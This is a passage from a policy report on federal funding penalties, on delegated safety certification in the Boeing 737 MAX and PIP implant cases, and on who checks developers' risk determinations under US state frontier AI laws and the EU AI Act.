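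States had two years to raise their drinking age to 21. After that, the government would withhold 5% of their highway construction money in the 1987 fiscal year and 10% in 1988. Texas stood to lose about $100 million over the two years and New York more than $90 million. All 27 remaining states had complied by 1988, most of them quickly. About 30% of Americans aged 16 to 20 lived under a drinking age of 21 in 1985, and over 90% did by 1987. The number of states with a drinking age of 21 was already rising, so the penalty did not cause all of this change, but it is unlikely that every reluctant state would have raised its drinking age within four years without it.

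Wyoming was the last state to comply. Its legislature defeated four bills to raise the drinking age from 19, but the state gave in after the federal government had withheld $11.8 million in 1986 and 1987 and was due to withhold another $8.2 million (Schwebke, 2025, *Last Call*). The loss may not have been permanent, because the 1984 law promised to return withheld money to states that complied later.

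Wyoming had reasons besides money to raise its drinking age. Once neighbouring states had raised theirs, teenagers drove into Wyoming to drink and then drove home drunk, and the state's highway patrol supported a higher age. Mike Sullivan, the governor at the time, believes the state would eventually have raised the age without federal pressure. He may be right, but the legislature had held out through two years of penalties and voted for the change only months before a third.

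The federal condition required states to have a drinking-age law but not to enforce it well. In 1991, researchers found that 97 of 100 liquor outlets in Washington, DC, sold alcohol to 17- and 18-year-olds. Police officers in four states told interviewers that their communities did not treat underage drinking as a priority. Even so, the Government Accountability Office reviewed 49 studies in 1987 and found that raising the age reduced alcohol-related crashes among the young people affected. Youth drink-driving also fell in states that had kept a drinking age of 21 since the 1930s, so the new laws can't explain the whole national decline.

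### Grants, then penalties, for the same law

Congress tried to get states to lower the blood-alcohol limit for drivers, first with a reward and then with a penalty. Most states used a limit of 0.10 grams per decilitre, and safety campaigners wanted every state to make driving at 0.08 an offence in itself. In 1997 legislators in 21 states introduced bills to do this but failed to pass them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drunk Driving*. In 1998 Congress offered extra grants to states with a 0.08 law.

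In October 2000 Congress added a penalty for states without a law setting the drunk-driving limit at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08%. *0.08 BAC Sanction* (2001), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, gives the schedule. The federal government would withhold 2% of certain highway construction funds from these states in fiscal year 2004, and the share would rise by two points a year to 8% in 2007. A state that complied by 2007 would get all the money back. After that, the withheld money would start to lapse, oldest first.

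The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of States with Different Types of Anti-DUI / DWI Legislation* lets readers compare the 0.08 limit with two other drink-driving laws. "Zero tolerance" laws set a limit of 0.02 or less for drivers under 21, and Congress threatened in 1995 to withhold highway money from states that had not passed one by 1999. Congress made no such threat over the third type of law, which lets officials take away a drunk driver's licence without waiting for a court.

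| In effect on 1 January | 0.08 limit | Zero tolerance under 21 | Licence revocation without a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 10 | 12 | 33 |
| 1996 | 13 | 28 | 38 |
| 1998 | 15 | 51 | 41 |
| 2000 | 18 | 51 | 41 |
| 2001 | 20 | 51 | 41 |
| 2002 | 29 | 51 | 41 |
| 2003 | 33 | 51 | 41 |
| 2004 | 47 | 51 | 42 |
| 2005 | 52 | 51 | 42 |

The second and third columns include Washington, DC. The first includes it from 2000, and Puerto Rico from 2002.

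The grants had little visible effect. AAA (2026), the motorists' association, reports that 15 states had a 0.08 law at the start of 1998, and that 18 states and Washington, DC, had one when the penalty passed in October 2000. Every state had one by the end of 2004. The biggest increase, from 33 to 47, came during 2003, and the deadline for avoiding the first penalty was 1 October that year. The last five places changed their laws during 2004, after the first withholding but while they could still recover the money.

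This doesn't prove that penalties work better than rewards, because the penalty was much larger and an equally large reward might also have worked. An official told the Alaska Legislature that a 0.08 law would bring the state about $348,000 in the first year and roughly $800,000 a year after that. Alaska's affected highway money was several times $40 million a year, so withholding 2% would cost the state several times $800,000 a year.

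Governing, a magazine about state and local government, quoted a different explanation from Wendy Hamilton, the president of Mothers Against Drunk Driving. She pointed out that states that complained about federal blackmail had also turned down the grants, so she thought their real motive was to please the alcohol industry. That may be true of some legislators, but a state that cared even a little about its independence might also have turned down $800,000.

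Zero tolerance laws are the clearest case of the threat alone being enough, because every state had one by January 1998, before the federal government could withhold any funds. States faced no penalty for lacking a licence revocation law, and adoption stalled at 41 or 42 states. A large majority still acted without a penalty, so in these cases penalties may mainly have brought in the last reluctant states.

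The drink-driving penalties were also more credible than the helmet penalty. Congress wrote the percentage and the starting date into the law, so nobody at the Department of Transportation had to decide when to penalize a state. For helmets, the timing was up to the Secretary, who waited eight years.

### How often agencies end funding

Automatic penalties are unusual. Most grant laws leave agencies to decide whether to withhold money, and they rarely do. Pasachoff quotes a 1937 study of federal grants that described withholding as a rarely used "formidable weapon", and she found agencies just as reluctant in 2014.

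Title VI has the most active record, nearly all of it from the law's first five years. The figure of more than 20% of southern districts in 1966 combines deferrals with terminations, so it does not show how many districts lost their money permanently. After the Nixon administration stopped enforcing the penalty, civil rights groups sued. In Adams v. Richardson (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington largely upheld an order requiring the government to start proceedings against districts it knew were breaking the law. Court supervision lasted until the same court ended the case in 1990, but it didn't make cut-offs common again.

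Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, carries the same penalty. Before 2025, lawyers often said that no college had ever lost its federal funding under it. The Education Department usually negotiated an agreement with the college instead. The threat of losing funds may have led colleges to sign these agreements, and the agreements may have changed what colleges did, but the enforcement record can't show how much of any change came from the threat.

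If a state fails to produce an adequate plan for cleaning up its air, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) starts a two-year countdown to highway sanctions under the Clean Air Act. After 18 months, new factories in the affected area must normally secure twice as much pollution reduction elsewhere as they will add. After 24 months, the federal government stops approving most highway projects there, with exceptions for safety and public transport. The EPA has seldom imposed highway sanctions, and the exact number is uncertain. That number also excludes states that fixed their plans shortly before the deadline, although the delay is meant to give states time to do so.

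Nobody seems to have published a count of the schools that have lost or repaid E-rate discounts under the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) because of a missing filter or a false certification. The Universal Service Administrative Company also recovers E-rate money for many other reasons, such as billing errors, so its total recoveries don't show how many schools broke CIPA's rules. Whether CIPA's repayment clause deters anyone is therefore unknown. Even a low count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that most schools run their filters properly or that auditors seldom check.

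### Are cut-offs too blunt to use?

The usual explanation for this restraint is that a cut-off punishes the people a grant is supposed to help. In southern schools, for example, Title I paid for the education of poor children, many of them black, so a district that lost its grant for mistreating black pupils then had less to spend on them.

Pasachoff replies that a cut-off can benefit the same people later by changing how this recipient and others behave (see the section on formal models). She also rejects the argument that cut-offs disrespect the states. A state that accepted federal money agreed to the terms, she argues, so holding it to them treats it as a responsible government. Many breaches have little to do with a state's policies anyway. When a state wrongly ends food stamps for tens of thousands of people, for example, the cause may be poor administration.

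She also rejects the idea that agencies can leave enforcement to private lawsuits. The Supreme Court has made it harder for individuals to sue over broken grant conditions, so agencies are the main enforcers of programmes that supplied almost a quarter of state and local spending in 2013.

She is right that agencies shouldn't rule out the penalty, but the highway cases support a milder version than the word "cut-off" suggests. The drink-driving penalties took between 2% and 10% of one kind of funding. States had years of notice and could recover the money by complying. A delayed road project is also easier to put right than a missed year of school or medical treatment. Agencies can sometimes use the same approach with other grants. In 2013, the Education Department planned to withhold only part of a school reform grant from Georgia.

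In 1966, the threat of a total funding cut-off pushed southern school boards toward desegregation. The threat could work because the boards were refusing to comply and could change their minds. Poor administration calls for a different remedy, because a welfare office with too few staff may only get worse if it loses money.

### Universities in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration began penalizing universities by cutting their funding, often with little warning. On 7 March it cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University, alleging that Columbia had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment. Two weeks later Columbia accepted most of the government's demands, including new protest rules and closer oversight of its Middle Eastern studies department. In July it agreed to pay the government $200 million, plus $21 million to settle claims of employment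 discrimination, and the government agreed to restore most of the grants.

Harvard received a longer list of demands in April, including an outside audit of the range of opinion among its students and staff. It refused, and within hours the government froze about $2.2 billion. Harvard sued, and in September Allison Burroughs, a federal trial judge in Boston, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment and ignored the procedure in Title VI. The government appealed in December.

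Before an agency can cut off funds under Title VI, it must warn the recipient and try to secure voluntary compliance. If that fails, it must offer a hearing and make a formal finding of a violation on the record. It must then report to Congress and wait 30 days. These steps help explain why terminations under Title VI have been so rare. A termination may affect only the particular programme in which the agency found discrimination.

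In November 2025 another federal judge, Rita Lin in San Francisco, stopped the administration from using the same methods against the University of California. The government had suspended $584 million in research grants at the university's Los Angeles campus and demanded more than $1 billion to settle its allegations. In her preliminary order, Lin too found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment and failed to follow the required procedure.

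The Supreme Court has been less helpful to grant recipients. In National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association (August 2025), it ruled 5–4 that challenges to the cancellation of medical research grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order an agency to keep funding someone. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) reports that across recent spending cases, lower courts have become more willing to review what the executive does with federal money, while the Supreme Court has mostly tried to send the disputes to the Court of Federal Claims.

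Columbia's settlement, which included payments and new rules, shows that a sudden loss of money can make a large institution accept the government's terms within weeks. It isn't good evidence that the penalty reduced harassment, because nobody has compared the treatment of Jewish students at universities that lost money with their treatment at similar universities that did not. The cancelled grants also paid for work unrelated to the alleged harassment, such as medical research.

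Pasachoff's defence of cut-offs does not cover these cases, because she was writing about recipients that had broken the terms of their grants. Here the government penalised the universities before it had established a violation through the process that Congress required. A university can't protect itself from such penalties just by obeying the law, so the threat gives it a reason to please the administration on other matters. Harvard, with an endowment of about $53 billion, could afford to refuse and sue. A smaller university with equally good legal arguments might have had to settle.

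### When a funding threat is likely to work

Anyone could check compliance with the highway laws by reading a state's statutes to see whether the drinking age was 21, so neither side could argue for long about who had complied. The desegregation guidelines worked better once they contained numbers. The 1965 version was so vague that a district could satisfy it by transferring a handful of black pupils. The 1966 version set specific targets, and districts with more money at stake desegregated just enough to meet them. When requirements are easy to check, however, recipients may do only the part that the government can see. A state can pass a drinking-age law without enforcing it in liquor shops, and a school can buy a filter without ever checking that it runs.

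The more a recipient dislikes a requirement, the larger the grant has to be, so no fixed share of a budget will work for every condition. Two percent of highway construction money was enough to get most of the remaining states to change their blood-alcohol limits, because a new limit costs a state little and most voters don't mind it. Southern school boards hated desegregation so much that, even with grants averaging 17% of their earlier spending, many desegregated by only a few percentage points.

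Withholding funds also works better when the recipient can't avoid the conditions. A state's drivers pay federal fuel tax whether or not the state gets its highway money back, so refusing the money is a bad deal. Southern school boards could avoid the conditions when a weak court order was enough to qualify them for federal funds. States without helmet laws escaped the penalty altogether when Congress abolished it. Large recipients often have enough support in the legislature to get a penalty repealed, and their compliance matters most.

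The last requirement is that recipients believe the threat. Automatic penalties with a fixed date worked well, even though almost no recipient lost money permanently. Discretionary penalties can also be believable, as they were in the South in 1966, but only while an administration is willing to impose them. The Nixon administration ended that threat, even though the text of Title VI stayed the same.

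Most of this evidence concerns states, school districts and universities, so it is a weak guide to how companies would behave. Hospitals are the closest comparison, because many are private. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) credits conditions on Medicare and Medicaid money with helping to desegregate southern hospitals. But a hospital that refused Medicare would have had to give up a large share of its older patients or treat them without federal payment, whereas a company can often turn down a grant and raise the money from investors. A company's managers may respond more strongly to a financial loss than state legislators do, though, because legislators' own income doesn't fall when their state loses highway funds.

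## Accident investigations: the Boeing 737 MAX and PIP breast implants

Repeat inspections can measure how often private findings are wrong, but they seldom reveal why. Accident investigators can find out by comparing drafts, reading internal messages and questioning staff. But inquiries as thorough as the one into the 737 MAX, which drew on 600,000 pages of records, happen only after a disaster. They therefore can't show how often delegation works, or whether the faults they uncover are also common where products turned out to be safe.

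### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in two stages. A type certificate approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate later confirms that a particular finished plane is safe to fly. Congress lets the FAA delegate work on both. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the agency authorises a unit inside a company to decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design or a plane meets the rules. The company pays the unit's members. It also picks and manages them, whereas the FAA appointed and supervised individual engineers under the older system.

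The fullest technical account of how this worked for the 737 MAX is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, who also had to make every finding the FAA had kept for itself. Each Boeing model had two technical staff assigned to it.

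At the start of the MAX project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance. The FAA delegated more of them as the project went on.

### One piece of software

The MAX was a new version of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make.

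Boeing's safety analysis rated the worst case of a false MCAS activation as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", the most serious category. Because the rating was not "catastrophic", Boeing's engineers let the software rely on a single sensor, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). A "hazardous" event had to be rarer than one in ten million flight hours. To meet that limit, Boeing put the chance that the plane would be in the relevant part of its flight range at one in a thousand, so the system itself could fail up to once in 10,000 hours. The international reviewers said this was not a standard way to show compliance.

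In its analysis, Boeing also assumed that a pilot would notice a false activation within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so by then it would have moved just over one degree, which a pilot could easily correct. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know what is about to go wrong. The reviewers found no studies supporting this figure, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic".

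In 2016, flight tests showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so the old version would have stopped by itself after about two seconds, however slowly the pilot reacted, while the new one could run for nine seconds and then start again.

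Boeing never updated its safety assessment for this change. The assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, but the low-speed function was added in Revision D, and the FAA certified the plane with Revision E. Boeing had concluded that high speed was still the critical case, and that several false activations were no worse than one because the crew would restore the plane's balance after each. A separate analysis of combined failures had already found that losing one sensor while the other gave false readings would be catastrophic. Boeing didn't revise that analysis for MCAS because it already contained a worst case, so Boeing missed what false readings from a single sensor could do.

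### What the FAA knew

Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a seldom-activated addition to an existing trim system. The agency focused instead on the engines, wing spoilers and landing gear. It relied on Boeing to say which changes from earlier models were significant, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, whose work Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

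Some people at the FAA knew about the 2016 change, because its test pilots had flown the plane and Boeing had mentioned the change in briefings that played down its importance. But Boeing submitted no documents detailing it, and key certification engineers told the inspector general that they hadn't known. The FAA received the formal risk assessments in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process, which FAA managers said wasn't unusual. Even then, it received only a summary of the hazard analysis, and the assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files. The FAA had originally planned to review the safety documents related to MCAS itself, but later delegated that review to Boeing's unit.

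The FAA made the decision about pilot training itself, without delegating it, and got that wrong too. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 without paying for simulator sessions. It removed MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that assessed training did not fully understand the system and approved a course that did not teach pilots how to respond to it. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that board. Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, had wanted simulator training, but Boeing talked it out of this, according to sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

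On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading on a Lion Air MAX made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. FAA engineers began asking detailed questions about the software in January 2019. They concluded in a draft report that an independent reader of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people.

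### The defence of delegation

The practical case for delegation is strong. Staffing an agency to second-guess every design decision would be prohibitively expensive, argues a commentary from the Cato Institute. It adds that an agency that comes under scrutiny only after accidents would demand more safety than the public wants to pay for. (The same commentary concedes that the public may believe the government has checked more than it has, which relieves companies of scrutiny they would otherwise face.)

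Cost does not justify having only 24 engineers. If an experienced engineer costs the FAA $200,000 a year, doubling the staff to 48 would cost under $5 million more a year. Even replacing Boeing's whole unit would cost $300 million a year, while the grounding of the MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Finding the people is harder, because most engineers who know Boeing's planes well enough to check them already work for Boeing.

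Defenders can also point to the safety record. The international reviewers noted that the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that American airlines had lost one passenger in more than a decade. A system that routinely approved dangerous designs could hardly have produced such a good record. But pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers share the credit, and much of the record comes from planes designed before Boeing's ODA unit began work in 2009. The MAX itself did far worse. Regulators grounded the fleet 22 months after its first passenger flight, when fewer than 400 were in service. Even if all of them had flown five times a day from the beginning, the world average rate would imply about half a fatal crash.

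Republicans and Democratic staff on the House committee agree that Boeing and the FAA broadly followed the established process. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, two senior Republicans on the committee treat this as a reason to re-examine the assumptions behind the certification decisions. The Democratic staff argued that two crashes of a compliant plane within five months proved the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". Republicans on the committee called the staff report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

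If the four-second assumption was bad, it matters less who applied it. It came from the FAA's guidance, and an FAA engineer who accepted it might have passed MCAS as readily as a Boeing engineer did. The international reviewers still believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, because they thought agency staff who understood MCAS would have treated it as a new use of the stabiliser and demanded a separate analysis. They were judging something that never happened, but they certify aircraft for a living, some of them at the FAA. They also wrote that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged.

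Boeing's own interests didn't protect it either. No plausible saving on simulator sessions was worth $20 billion, so a company that understood the risk would have fixed the software. The House staff found that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Boeing was biased, like the crane maker in the section on formal models, but it also underestimated the risk. Delegating to a better-informed company helps only if someone there has put the information together.

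Pressure on staff made that harder. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on unit members, who had to try to resolve a concern inside Boeing before taking it to the FAA. The Department of Transportation inspector general's main report of February 2021, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did not make its members adequately independent. In some documented cases, managers had pressed them to approve work without enough time to review it. Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million (about a hundredth of the list price of one MAX) to settle two FAA cases that included allegations of such pressure, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

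### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* lists the main steps. FAA staff now approve or reject each new member of a manufacturer's design unit. Companies must investigate any alleged interference with unit members and report the results, and members may speak to FAA officials at any time. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information and later changes to it, the duty that would have mattered most for MCAS. Independent panels of specialists review new projects for risks the main team might have missed.

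The list describes policies, so it can't show whether worried engineers at Boeing now report their safety concerns, and there are reasons for doubt. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. In mid-2026, two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations were still open, including one to update the rule for certifying changes to old designs.

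The FAA's handling of the MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, suggests that the agency now delegates less of the work. It approved the design on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade. The FAA (2026) said its staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and safety assessments, and had required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts.

Boeing had a separate power to issue airworthiness certificates for finished planes. The FAA took it away for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022, after problems with production quality. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue the certificates again in alternate weeks. On 20 July 2026, it returned the power for all MAX and 787 planes. The FAA (2026) said it had seen comparable production quality over eight months, whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates.

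Having Boeing and the FAA issue airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks is a sensible way to test a delegate, and regulators could use this method much more widely. But it is weaker than a back-check because Boeing and the FAA looked at different planes and Boeing knew whose week it was. The announcement also gave no figures. If Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's tended to miss the same defects, their results would have matched anyway. In January 2024 a door panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX because the factory had not refitted four bolts, even though the FAA, not Boeing, had been issuing the airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes since 2019.

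The final check that a plane matches its design could not have prevented the 2018 and 2019 crashes, because both planes carried the software that the FAA had certified. Whether Boeing is fit to make that check is a separate question from whether it is fit to judge the design.

### PIP and its certifier

Boeing's engineers may have believed their findings. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, committed deliberate fraud.

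In the European Union, a maker of higher-risk medical devices needs a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national government has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, in 1997. In its file, PIP named a medical-grade silicone gel, but from 2001 it filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel that it mixed from industrial silicone.

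The 1993 EU directive required TÜV to assess PIP's quality system (its written procedures for designing, making and checking implants) and to visit periodically to confirm that PIP followed them. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to examine the design file. The directive allowed unannounced visits and product tests but did not routinely require either.

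TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never tested an implant or looked at the company's business records. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before the inspectors came.

The French medicines regulator exposed the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A British government review in 2012 estimated that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel caused cancer. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

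By then PIP was bankrupt and its insurance covered only women treated in France, so thousands of patients sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received her implants in 2008, argued that TÜV could have caught the fraud just by reading delivery notes and invoices. A factory making 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 grams of gel, would need 30 tonnes of approved gel annually, and a much smaller purchase would have been hard to explain.

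In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held in Schmitt's case that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the system exists to protect patients, but left each country to decide when a careless certifier must pay them. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing had alerted TÜV to a possible problem. In 2020, it accepted in another case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients.

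French courts disagreed over whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015. In January 2017 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay €60 million to 20,000 other women, or €3,000 each as a first payment. France's highest court overturned the Aix ruling in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where an appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV maintained throughout that it had done what the directive required and was itself a victim of the fraud.

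A certifier that must investigate only when it suspects a problem has a reason not to look for one. The EU largely closed this gap with rules that took effect in 2021, which require a notified body to make at least one surprise visit every five years and test samples of the product. Five years is a long time, but a manufacturer using the wrong gel would have to hide it every day because it couldn't predict the date of the visit.

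### Changed products and unpaid damages

In both cases, the certificate covered a product that the manufacturer had since changed. European rules, like the FAA's process, required the manufacturer to report important changes, which let it decide what was important or stay silent. The best protection is for someone else to compare the final product with the file. At Boeing, an assistant with no training in aerodynamics could have noticed that the safety assessment covered Revision C of the requirements and the plane used Revision E. That would have given an engineer a reason to ask what had changed, though it wouldn't have proved that MCAS was dangerous.

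A regulator needs enough expertise to assess what a developer tells it. The FAA delegated certification work to Boeing partly because it had too few experienced engineers. International reviewers thought that FAA staff may then have been too little involved to gain the technical insight they needed to assess compliance. Delegation can therefore create a shortage of expertise that later justifies more delegation. In the PIP case, knowledge was divided between TÜV, which had access to the factory, and the surgeons and French regulator, who had the reports of ruptures. Either set of facts looked much less alarming without the other.

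Protection for employees who speak up would have helped in different ways at Boeing and PIP. A Boeing unit member under pressure to sign could have called an outside authority if the company's procedures had made that easy. PIP's workers were hiding evidence on the owner's orders, and some risked prosecution as well as their jobs. An unannounced inspection is much more useful than a hotline against that kind of fraud.

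Liability could push certifiers to check more carefully, but American law largely protects the government from it. In United States v. Varig Airlines (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected claims against the United States over a Boeing 707 that had caught fire in flight. The government had certified the plane by spot-checking the maker's work, and the Court held that how closely to check was a policy choice that victims could not challenge in a damages suit. Families of the MAX victims could sue Boeing, which had the money to pay, but PIP's patients had nobody solvent to sue except the certifier. Holding certifiers liable gives them a reason to test more and to drop suspicious clients, though it also raises their fees and may lead some to stop certifying. Some bills propose immunity for private verifiers of AI models, which would leave a bankrupt developer's victims worse off than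 PIP's patients, who could at least sue the certifier.

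## Who makes the safety determination under frontier AI laws and bills

Three US states have passed safety laws for frontier AI. Under all three, the developer decides how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, then tests its own model against that threshold. The laws differ mainly in who checks the developer's work afterwards.

In a *compliance audit*, an outsider checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. In an *adequacy assessment*, an outsider judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. A developer that promises very little can pass a compliance audit every year but should fail an adequacy assessment.

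### The three state laws

California acted first, with the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, test models against them and decide whether to release a model.

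The Legislature defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. But the Legislature set no test, score or probability, so each developer has to turn the definition into a threshold it can measure.

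California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The law doesn't require anyone to judge whether the framework is adequate. A developer may also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, a developer whose model exceeded a threshold in its framework could raise the threshold, release the model the next day and explain the change a month later. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments with the release, so outsiders might notice the change sooner.

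Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits, but SB 53 does not.

The New York legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she complained in an accompanying memorandum that, as drafted, it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments she negotiated removed the ban, and that the final act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB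 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act adds a possible reviewer, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). How closely the office examines developers' findings will depend on the rules it writes and the staff it can hire.

Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The details below come from the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the version the state Senate sent to the House.

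The Illinois auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, which includes following the developer's own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid it from copying them or taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each.

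The developer still picks and pays its auditor, as industrial plants did under Gujarat's old rules. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year.

### When a federal rule can replace a state one

SB 53 allows developers to meet its incident reporting requirements by following a federal standard that California has approved. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, even if it does not require reports to California. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard counts as meeting the state's reporting requirements for as long as it does so, and violates SB 53 if it breaks that standard.

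The substitution applies only to incident reporting, so the developer must still publish a framework, follow it and issue transparency reports. New York's new office can likewise approve federal standards for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. The engrossed Illinois bill treats a developer that follows a designated federal standard as complying with the whole act, but that standard must also require third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

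### Europe, and self-assessment elsewhere

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluation. The Commission can fine the company and, if necessary, order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

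Companies that sign the 2025 Code of Practice set their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, report their findings on each model to the AI Office, and agree not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. They also agree to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

A company may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act, but following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Only an official European standard could do that, and none exists yet for general-purpose models, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The AI Office can therefore review a company's finding even when the company followed the Code, so it defers to the company only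 in part. It is less certain whether the AI Office will use that power against a large American company. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who considers such enforcement politically fragile.

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, such as Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Of these, 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some offering both. Only six were in binding law, and two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, imposed an evaluation duty on the model's developer. (The paper's abstract counts only the EU.) Most provisions named a kind of test without stating what result would count as passing.

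These figures describe legal texts, so they don't measure how often or how honestly anyone carries out the tests. The study also leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. It still shows that the American states are not unusual in letting developers judge themselves. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's body can act on its findings.

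### Two California bills and a White House accord

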